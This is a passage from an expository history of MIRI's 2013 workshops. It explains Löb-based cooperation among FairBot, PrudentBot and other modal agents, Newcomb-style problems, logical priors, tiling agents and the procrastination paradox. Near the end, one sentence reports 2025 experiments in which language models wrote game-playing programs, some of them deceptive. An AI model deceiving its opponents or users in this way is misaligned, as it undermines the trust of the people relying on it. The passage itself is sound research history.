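The Gaifman condition also has a drawback. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (June 2026), a paper on the limits of computable inductive logic, considers probability functions that satisfy this condition and interpret arithmetic by the standard whole numbers, with no infinitesimals or other extras. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function. The function would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so a definition of it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Campbell-Moore's criticism of the draft is therefore right, but fixing the fault by returning to the standard numbers has this serious drawback.

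Demski has meanwhile applied infinitesimals to truth itself. *Infinitesimally False*, his recent essay with a co-author, starts from a logic in which a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, so that the liar sentence gets 1/2. Greg Restall showed in 1994 that this breaks down once the language can express claims about all numbers at once, by constructing a sentence whose degree of truth can be neither 1 nor anything less. The essay proposes to give that sentence a value infinitesimally below 1, which blocks Restall's argument, but it does not prove that the whole theory is consistent. It also raises the possibility that the construction yields only an endless series of theories, each able to express truth for the smaller ones but not for itself, as in Tarski's hierarchy.

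## April 2013: programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

MIRI's second workshop, from 3 to 24 April 2013, was deliberately much less focused than the first. MIRI wanted to try as many open problems with as many people as possible, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute later. The four participants from November returned, and eight others joined them: Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley, Benja Fallenstein from Bristol, and Patrick LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin. Because of scheduling, only five of the twelve stayed for all three weeks.

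The workshop made the most progress on three problems. Participants improved the November reflection principle. They also improved an idea of Fallenstein's for getting around the Löbian obstacle, which contributed to the work on self-trust later that year. The third problem, how two programs could come to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, led to the workshop's best-known paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues.

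### A game between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Say they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect in a single round, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

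Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. They are in the same position and will reason in the same way, so they will make the same choice, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject it, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

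The argument can draw on more information if each player is a computer program that receives the other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can obtain its own code by the self-printing trick behind the diagonal lemma. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and named the general idea program equilibrium, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are an example, because a player who switches to another program meets defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. *Program equilibrium*, a later game theory paper, recounts that Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem, by which programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome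 that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent.

But if two people write CliqueBot with different variable names, their programs defect against each other. A list of approved programs helps only with programs that somebody thought of in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but when two such programs meet, neither ever finishes, because each runs the other, which runs the first again.

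### FairBot

A program can avoid this regress by looking for a proof about its opponent instead of running that opponent. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, since each would then be right to cooperate, but so does mutual defection. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

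1. □B → A and □A → B, from the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Neither has to assume at the start that the other will cooperate. The proof is finite, and one can write it out by following the steps of Löb's argument.

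Two copies of FairBot cooperate because cooperation is the action for which FairBot needs a proof. If a program instead defected when PA proved that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperated, two copies of it would defect by the same reasoning.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal theories. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". It is enough that both theories contain a common part in which the argument can be carried out.

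### What LaVictoire brought and what the group added

Before the workshop, Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, had already found FairBot and proved that it cooperates with itself. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result based on interviews with many of its contributors, starts with a December 2011 post in which Slepnev presented a formal model of updateless decision theory, joint work with Vladimir Nesov, a graduate student in Moscow. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, applied the model to proving cooperation in Peano arithmetic.

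LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, wanted to do the same for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of every copy of its own reasoning. In April 2012 he thought he had succeeded, but he got little reaction online. In July, while in the Bay Area for a CFAR workshop, he found Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Christiano, who encouraged him to continue. In August Slepnev showed him that his program, later named Masquerade, had a fatal flaw because of Löb's theorem. LaVictoire repaired it in September by letting the program move up through stronger formal theories. Slepnev also insisted that the work needed a result about optimality. LaVictoire proposed a definition of optimality, and in October found that Masquerade did not meet it.

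He came to Berkeley with a working program, a draft paper and an unsolved problem. Early in the workshop he gave the others a tutorial on Masquerade, and their attempts to adjust it led to the general idea of a modal agent. Bárász and Herreshoff then wrote a computer program that works out how any two reasonably simple modal agents will play. The group had found nothing better than Masquerade until it could test candidates with this program. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano found PrudentBot, which does what Masquerade could not.

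The evidence that this workshop influenced the work is stronger than for November 2012, because it is fairly clear what existed before and after. LaVictoire had been working on this for a year, mostly at a distance, and in three weeks together he and the other participants developed the general theory, the tool and the best example. But none of it came from newcomers to the subject. Four of the paper's six authors had attended the November workshop, and LaVictoire and Fallenstein had been writing about these questions on Less Wrong.

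### Modal agents

FairBot has a weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues think the word "agent" misleads us into seeing this as decency. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Anything whose behaviour doesn't depend on your reasoning can play the part of CooperateBot, or of DefectBot, which always defects.

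PrudentBot adds a second test. Write PA+1 for the theory PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 for PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with X if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second test screens out opponents that would cooperate with anybody.

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. The choice of a modal agent depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's choices, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. In symbols, it cooperates exactly when a certain formula is true, and every mention of the opponent's behaviour in that formula stands inside a box, □. PrudentBot's formula is

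□(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

The second half is about PA+1 because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency, ¬□⊥. Every modal agent treats two programs the same way if PA can prove that they always behave alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it responds to the text of its opponent's code.

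### Computing a match level by level

A standard method from the logic of provability determines how two modal agents play without a search for proofs. It gives every sentence about the match a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every such sentence is true there, including □⊥. Level 0 is thus an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. PA proves the sentences true at every level, and PA+1 proves those true from level 1 up. Because PA and the theories above it are in fact consistent, the agents' actual moves are the ones they make at all sufficiently high levels.

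We can fill in the table one level at a time, even when each agent's choice depends on the other's. Every mention of the opponent is inside a box, so what an agent does at one level depends only on what happened at lower levels.

The table also stops changing by level k, where k is the number of boxes in the formulas. Once a box is false at some level, it stays false at every higher level, so each box can change only once. If no box changes from one level to the next, nothing changes afterwards.

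Here are three matches, with the choice of the first-named program first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if the box □(DefectBot cooperates with FairBot) is true. Every box is true at level 0, so FairBot cooperates there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so the box is false at level 1 and above, and FairBot defects at those levels. The real outcome is mutual defection. But because FairBot cooperates at level 0, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, whereas PA+1 can.

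**PrudentBot against FairBot.** FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 up, so it passes PrudentBot's second test at every level. Each program then needs only a proof that the other cooperates. Both cooperate at level 0, and at every higher level they cooperate again because both have cooperated at all lower levels. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason. If the second test used PA instead of PA+1, FairBot would fail it because it cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, and the changed PrudentBot could no longer cooperate with FairBot or with itself.

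PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. CooperateBot always passes the first test, but the second requires it to defect against DefectBot from level 1 up, which it never does. Because this failure first appears at level 1, the second test's box is still true at level 1 and becomes false at level 2. PA+2 can therefore prove that PrudentBot defects, but PA+1 cannot.

PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent cannot do all this without checking how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose an agent X checks only how its opponent treats X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot finds that proof and cooperates with X, and PA can prove that it does. X's check gives the same result for FairBot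 as for CooperateBot, so X has to cooperate with both.

### Why there is no best modal agent

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. A similar limit applies to modal agents, even though they cannot react to the text of a program. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y behave differently towards some modal agent W, there is a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Z cooperates with an opponent if it can prove, in a strong enough theory, that the opponent treats W as X does. So no modal agent does at least as well as every other against all modal opponents.

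Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot gets only 1. It is hard to count this as a flaw in PrudentBot, since nobody trying to win would submit TrollBot. We might therefore want a weaker kind of optimality that ignores such opponents.

JustBot is another obstacle. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It behaves exactly like FairBot, except that its choice doesn't depend on how X treats JustBot itself. A program that could tell the two apart by their source code could cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, scoring 3 against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because it has to treat the two alike.

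The last obstacle is a family of opponents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot defects at every level from 0 to K. Above level K, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated with it at every level from K on. Suppose a modal agent defects against DefectBot from some level n up. If K is at least n, the agent can't yet distinguish WaitFairBot from DefectBot at level K, so it defects, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. A bigger formula lets an agent wait longer, but there is always a WaitFairBot that waits longer than the agent does. Even the simple CooperateBot gets every WaitFairBot to cooperate.

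Even so, Barasz and colleagues did not prove that every sensible notion of optimality fails, and they listed finding one that works as an open problem. They thought PrudentBot was "good enough" for the modal agents one would expect to meet. That seems reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which opponents are likely, which the theory does not supply.

### September 2013: decision theory

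A different group of eleven took up these questions again at the workshop of 7 to 13 September. LaVictoire, Christiano, Stiennon and Yudkowsky attended, as did Slepnev, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, who had developed much of the background on the decision theory mailing list. The other four were the philosopher Kenny Easwaran of the University of Southern California, Cameron Freer of MIT, Ilya Shpitser of Southampton and Andreas Stuhlmüller of MIT and Stanford.

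Easwaran found that the claim about WaitFairBot was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but the proof grew so long that LaVictoire, who saw the result as minor, cut it, and the published paper has only a sketch in a footnote. According to MIRI, the draft needed another repair in December, when Fallenstein noticed that it did not properly show that the play of two modal agents depends only on their formulas. The later workshops evidently served as a kind of review for the paper, which had been on Less Wrong since June. The corrected version appeared in January 2014.

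The meeting also produced a toy problem, which Yudkowsky published as *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). In the original Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor called Omega puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice brings about, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about the world, recommends taking only the closed box.

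In the new version, the big box contains a visible number, 1033. Omega's bank pays you $1 million if the number is prime. Omega chooses a prime if it predicts that you will take only that box, and a composite number if it predicts that you will take both. Separately, a lottery picks a number at random and pays you $2 million if that number is composite. By coincidence, it has also picked 1033. You have two minutes to decide, without using a calculator or factoring the number.

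Causal and evidential reasoning both lead to taking both boxes here, as *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) explains. The causal theorist does so for the extra $1,000. The evidential theorist does so because taking both is evidence that 1033 is composite, which would mean $2 million from the lottery. Under functional decision theory, the later form of Yudkowsky's approach, you take one box because your way of deciding influences Omega's number but not the lottery's.

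To compare the three theorists' winnings, suppose that half the lottery's numbers are composite and that Omega never makes a mistake and copies the lottery's number whenever it can. The causal theorist then averages $1,001,000, all but $1,000 of it from the lottery. The evidential theorist gets $2,001,000 on days when the lottery number is composite. On other days Omega can't copy the lottery's prime, because the evidential theorist would respond to the match by taking both boxes. Omega shows a different prime instead, and the evidential theorist takes one box and gets $1 million, which brings the average to $1,500,500. The functional theorist averages $2 million.

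One unpersuaded reader pointed out that among people who see matching numbers, those who take both boxes nearly always leave with about $2 million, while those who take one nearly always leave with $1 million. The reply is that taking both boxes means you see matching numbers when you were going to get the $2 million anyway, but doesn't make you more likely to get it. The problem as stated also doesn't specify how Omega chooses among numbers that fit its prediction. If Omega never showed the evidential theorist a matching number, that theorist would always take one box and do as well as the functional one. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption about Omega, though a fairly mild one.

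### Betting on a digit of pi

Slepnev brought a harder problem to the September meeting and wrote up the results two days after it ended, in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). Most of the ideas were his and Christiano's, and built on Dai's. Suppose Omega checks a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $1,000. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. Someone who can't work out the digit should agree in advance to pay. Someone who finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 sees only a request for $1,000 and refuses. But a less capable agent writing a more capable successor will want the successor to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an earlier post on the same puzzle, had raised the question of what it could mean for an agent to keep a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical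 statements that it does not revise even after calculating the answer.

The group first tried to build theories at random by adding one axiom at a time, as in the November 2012 work, but checking only that each theory had no short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because both an axiom and its negation may lead to a short contradiction. Next, the group scored complete theories by how many consistency checks they passed, and said that one statement counterfactually implies another if adding the second doesn't lower the best available score. Under that definition, PA implies both its own consistency and its own inconsistency, since adding either one gives a consistent theory.

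The third attempt worked better. It starts with several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". It draws valid proofs from them at random, favouring short ones, and considers those that prove "if the agent does this, it gets such-and-such an amount". The probability of each amount is the share of these proofs that give that amount. But an agent that gave the two theories equal weight would bet blindly on the digit when it could have calculated it. To fix this, the agent chooses a program to run next instead of an action, and can choose one that does the calculation. Slepnev called the result "UDT1.5" because he did not want to use up a major version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

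These notes and Yudkowsky's problem were the workshop's quick results. MIRI also reported some progress on formalising updateless decision theory and said write-ups were coming. Easwaran had an idea at the workshop for classifying Newcomb-like problems and the theories that address them, but did not publish it until 2019, in a philosophy journal.

### Programs that cannot search for ever

FairBot and PrudentBot as defined so far cannot be run as programs, because they act on whether a proof exists, and a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is none to find. A usable FairBot has to stop searching at some point, say after checking every proof of up to k symbols, and defect if it has found none.

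Barasz and colleagues noted briefly that logicians knew of versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with suitable limits all their theorems would carry over to programs like these limited FairBots. One might expect two such FairBots to defect instead, because proving that the other cooperates seems to require following its search through all the proofs of up to k symbols, and a proof recording that search would be far longer than k.

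Critch later worked this out in full. Here □ₖφ means that PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols, and p(k) is a statement about the number k. A simplified form of his theorem is that if PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k, then PA proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. When p(k) is the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", the theorem shows that they do cooperate once k is large enough.

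The proof that they cooperate reasons about the search from outside, without following its steps. It only has to mention the number k, which takes about as many symbols as k has digits. As k grows, the proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. There is no similarly short proof that they defect. FairBot defects only after failing to find a proof, and showing that no proof of up to k symbols exists is the sort of task that needs a long argument.

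This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. With an alphabet of 30 symbols there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100, so a program that checked them all would never finish, and the necessary proofs are longer than 100 symbols. A program might search for proofs more cleverly, or its opponent might supply one. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, since it assumed a perfectly reliable exchange of code and required intractable computations. They answered the question of whether intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with "In a word, no, not yet," and claimed only to have shown that such cooperation is possible.

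According to MIRI, LaVictoire valued the work as "a toy universe" for studying decision theory. He compared it to Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which showed how reciprocity can succeed among simple programs. The comparison is fair in terms of method, but Axelrod's players only needed to remember earlier rounds, which people and animals can do, while modal agents need to prove theorems about each other.

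### Open-source game theory since then

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) is a condensed version of the paper, written for a workshop on multi-agent systems at AAAI-14, a large AI conference. The study of games between players who can read each other's code is now called open-source game theory.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the original framework by defining modal agents for any game, with several formulas for an agent that has more than two actions. In some games, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is more than one good outcome and the players disagree about which is best, so proofs of cooperation don't determine which one they should cooperate on. Barasz and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem, together with games of three or more players, such as three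 agents dividing a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how MIRI's researchers moved from modal agents, which rely on proofs, to methods based on probabilistic prediction, including logical induction. Löb's theorem does not apply to these methods in the same way, which partly removed the obstacle to self-trust but also removed the mechanism that made FairBots cooperate. The post starts from a program called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to its opponent's cooperating. If two NicerBots predict each other accurately, each must cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the other, which is possible only when both probabilities have reached the maximum. The drawback is that NicerBot will sometimes cooperate with DefectBot.

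*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows how to make simulation work after all. Its program cooperates with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code against itself and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but at every step there is a 5% chance that the program simply cooperates and ends the chain. This takes 20 steps on average, and each program in the chain then copies the cooperation, so both players cooperate. With the payoffs used above, an opponent that always defects would average 1.1 against it, while one that cooperates gets 2. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot even though defecting would gain it more, and DefectBot can exploit it one time in twenty. These are small faults for a program that anyone could write in a few lines, and its simplicity makes the proof-based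 approach look like a laborious way to get cooperation in this particular game.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* argues that advanced AI agents differ in important ways from the players game theorists usually study, and proposes a broader research agenda for the game theory of such agents. One possible difference is that AI agents can read each other, but reading today's systems is not much like reading FairBot. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can prove from these what it will do in a game. Some researchers have therefore studied weaker kinds of transparency, such as letting each agent see a single number measuring how similar the two are.

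Language models can also write the programs that play games of this kind. In experiments in 2025, researchers had them submit programs and read their opponents' programs between rounds. Some of the programs were cooperative and others deceptive. This is closer to the setting of April 2013, because an opponent can analyse a short program even when it can't analyse the model that wrote it.

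## July to December 2013: trusting a successor and guessing at unproved mathematics

MIRI's other three workshops in the second half of 2013 dealt with how an agent that relies on proofs could trust a successor, and what probability to give a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI reported that the July meeting made less progress per day than April's. The November meeting, which the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford, led so directly into December's that it is hard to say what each contributed. One sign of November's contribution is that a December report on self-trust credits Jacob Hilton, who attended the Oxford meeting but not December's in Berkeley.

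### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky brought a draft about self-trust to the April workshop and revised it heavily because of the progress made there. He and Herreshoff released it in June as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles, in their sense, if it will approve a successor with the same goals and strength of reasoning, which will approve another like itself, and so on, as a tile repeats across a floor.

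The Löbian obstacle looks like this when the agents have an explicit goal. Agent A has a theory T, which contains PA, and a goal G, such as "the world survives". It performs an action b only after proving b → G, "if b happens, G holds". To approve a successor B with the same theory, goal and rule, without knowing what B will do, A would have to argue:

1. Suppose B performs some action b.
2. B acts only on proofs, so T proves b → G. In symbols, □(b → G).
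3. Therefore b → G.
4. Since b happens, G holds.

A can check line 2 by reading B's code, but Löb's theorem blocks line 3 unless T already proves b → G. For example, if b is "launch every missile", A cannot prove that the world would survive b, so it cannot prove that a proof of survival would be correct. A also cannot prove that B will never find such a proof, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. A theory that proves some sentence is unprovable therefore also proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

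A reader of Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013, posted under the username So8res) proposed a shortcut in which A would require B to act only on proofs in T and to build only successors that do the same. The reader saw one drawback, that no agent in the line could ever improve its logic. Another drawback is that A would approve B for following the rule without having shown that following it achieves G. A would also have no way to judge a successor designed differently.

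### A tower with no bottom

A tower of ever weaker theories avoids the obstacle for only finitely many steps, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a tower that descends forever, which they called a waterfall. In the simplest version, each theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom □ₙ₊₁φ → φ, where □ₙ₊₁ means "Tₙ₊₁ proves". An agent using T₀ could build one using T₁, which could build one using T₂, and so on.

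Unfortunately, every theory in the simple waterfall is inconsistent. The quickest proof uses a result about circular definitions that Will Sawin, of Princeton, found at the December workshop with some help from Fallenstein. The waterfall's definition is circular because it describes each theory in terms of the next, and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up Sawin's proof that two lists of theories satisfying such a definition must be equivalent. Suppose PA proves that the lists are equivalent. Every theory in either list contains PA, so it also proves this and can replace "the first list proves" with "the second list proves" in its axioms. The lists are therefore equivalent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if PA proves the lists equivalent, then they are equivalent. By Löb's theorem, PA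 then proves that they are equivalent.

If every Tₙ proves everything, the theories satisfy the definition of the waterfall, because when Tₙ₊₁ proves every φ, the axioms □ₙ₊₁φ → φ let Tₙ prove every φ too. By Sawin's theorem, this is the only solution. Fallenstein had expected different ways of making a circular definition precise to give different theories, and Sawin had guessed the opposite.

Herreshoff got round the inconsistency with an odd-looking condition. ZFC is the standard theory of sets, which is much stronger than PA. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and weaken each axiom of Tₙ to

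ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can confirm any particular case by decoding n and checking it. So each Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁ completely. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot prove that every theory in the list trusts the next, and the proof of inconsistency no longer works.

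### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff's theories are consistent, but they prove some false statements. The December participants worked out why by imagining a line of agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, where Aₙ uses the theory Tₙ. The agents all want somebody to press a certain button and do not care when. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press it, and presses it itself only if there is no such proof.

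Let Pₙ be the sentence "some agent after Aₙ presses the button". Aₙ can prove Pₙ by considering two cases. If Aₙ₊₁ presses the button, Pₙ is true. If Aₙ₊₁ does not press it, Aₙ₊₁ must have a proof of Pₙ₊₁ in Tₙ₊₁. Aₙ trusts that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so it concludes that some agent after Aₙ₊₁ presses the button, which again makes Pₙ true. Aₙ has now proved Pₙ, so it leaves the button alone. But every agent in the line reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, and every theory has proved something false.

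The argument applies to any computable list of theories in which each one fully trusts the next. It uses nothing specific to ZFC or ψ, so a different condition could not have made the waterfall work.

Readers of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a later post about the puzzle, disagreed over whether it matters. One blamed the paradox on a chain of reasoning with no starting point, and noted that somebody will press the button if the universe is finite or if the first agent builds a countdown into its successors. Another doubted that anyone could keep passing the task on forever in real life, and asked what problem the paradox was supposed to reveal. They are right that any deadline removes the paradox, but the waterfall was meant to work without a countdown, and an agent that has one will eventually run out of steps, as in the tower.

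### Theories that trust each other and are right

The participants kept the infinite list by asking for less trust. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Christiano in which Tₙ consists of PA and the single axiom

ψ(n) → (Tₙ₊₁ is consistent).

As before, PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each theory proves the next one consistent.

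To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀, which therefore belongs to the ordinary tower. ZFC proves every theory in that tower consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

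If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can do that only if it is inconsistent, so if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the later theories follows one at a time. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that as well and would itself be inconsistent.

Unlike Herreshoff's theories, these are also sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA, and the conclusion of that axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

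Trusting Tₙ₊₁ to be consistent is enough for some purposes. A Π₁ statement makes a claim about all whole numbers that a computer can check for any one of them. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ statement, there would be a counterexample, Tₙ₊₁ could verify it by calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. So Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, also proves that any Π₁ statement provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. "The world is never destroyed" is a Π₁ statement, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world up to any given time. Agents with that goal can therefore tile for ever, but there is no such guarantee for an agent whose goal is that somebody eventually presses the button.

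The agents also lose some proving power at each step. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. Logicians often measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, a kind of infinite number. No infinite sequence of ordinals keeps decreasing, so by this measure all the theories have the same strength from some point on. Fallenstein guessed that they all have the strength of PA from the start, but had no time to check.

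A reader objected that the sequence was useless because one could always use T₀, which contains all the others. Fallenstein replied that by the same argument one should never use T₀, since T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent" is stronger. An agent using T₀ can build another that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀, which seemed enough reason to study T₁.

Logicians already knew both kinds of sequence. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a computable list of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Haim Gaifman had asked whether such a list could exist. Łełyk and Walsh credit Albert Visser with a list of consistent but unsound theories, each fully trusting the next. His construction also switches off the special axioms at the first proof of a contradiction in set theory.

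Łełyk and Walsh also report a theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh showing that trust can extend to Π₂ statements, one level beyond the Π₁ statements that Fallenstein had suggested might be the limit without running into the procrastination paradox. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a computer can check any particular x and y. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. By the theorem, there is a computable list of theories that each trust the next about all Π₂ statements and prove no false ones. So an agent can safely pass on a goal such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

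No such list exists for Σ₂ statements, which have the form "there is an x such that for every y…". An agent presses the button only if no number codes a suitable proof, so "some later agent presses the button" means that there is a later agent such that, for every number, the number does not code a suitable proof. This is a Σ₂ statement, and the procrastinating agents' reasoning turns any such list into one that proves false Σ₂ statements. Łełyk and Walsh also study lists that no program can compute. Some of these do better, but an AI could not use them to choose a successor.

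### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein had begun a different approach before April, and the April participants improved it. It lets an agent and its successor use the same theory. The approach, called "parametric polymorphism", has an agent reason without knowing the value of a certain number. The name comes from programming, where polymorphic code works whatever type of data it receives.

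In outline, we add to PA a symbol κ for some whole number that the theory does not specify. For each statement φ(κ), we then add the axiom that if κ is above 0 and this same theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The theory is sound whatever κ is. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the theorems are true when κ is 4, then the new axioms are true when κ is 5, because they require only that the theorems be true at 4. The theorems are therefore true at 5 as well, and the same argument works for each larger number. Löb's theorem does not cause a problem, because the new axioms apply only if κ is above 0, which the theory cannot prove.

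We can think of κ as the number of steps an agent vouches for. Suppose B acts only on proofs that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. From such a proof, A can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after B takes over. But A takes the first step itself, which brings the total to the κ steps A had to vouch for.

However, the agent reaches conclusions only about κ steps, never about the unlimited future. Successive agents can also still lose strength. An agent that assumes κ is at least 10 can approve one that assumes only that κ is at least 9 and so can prove less, but it cannot approve a copy of itself. In December the participants considered a conjecture that one version of the method avoids this loss, and Fallenstein wrote a short report showing that it does not.

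They also combined parametric polymorphism with the sound sequence, to cover goals that do not obviously have the Π₁ form. Soares wrote up the result as "Fallenstein's Monster" because it looked stitched together. Fallenstein hoped something prettier would soon replace it.

Nik Weaver, a mathematician who attended only the first day of the December workshop, gave the others a tutorial on a paper he had written in reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), the paper was about paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness. Fallenstein responded with a post on what this would mean for trust among AIs.

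### Tiling without proofs

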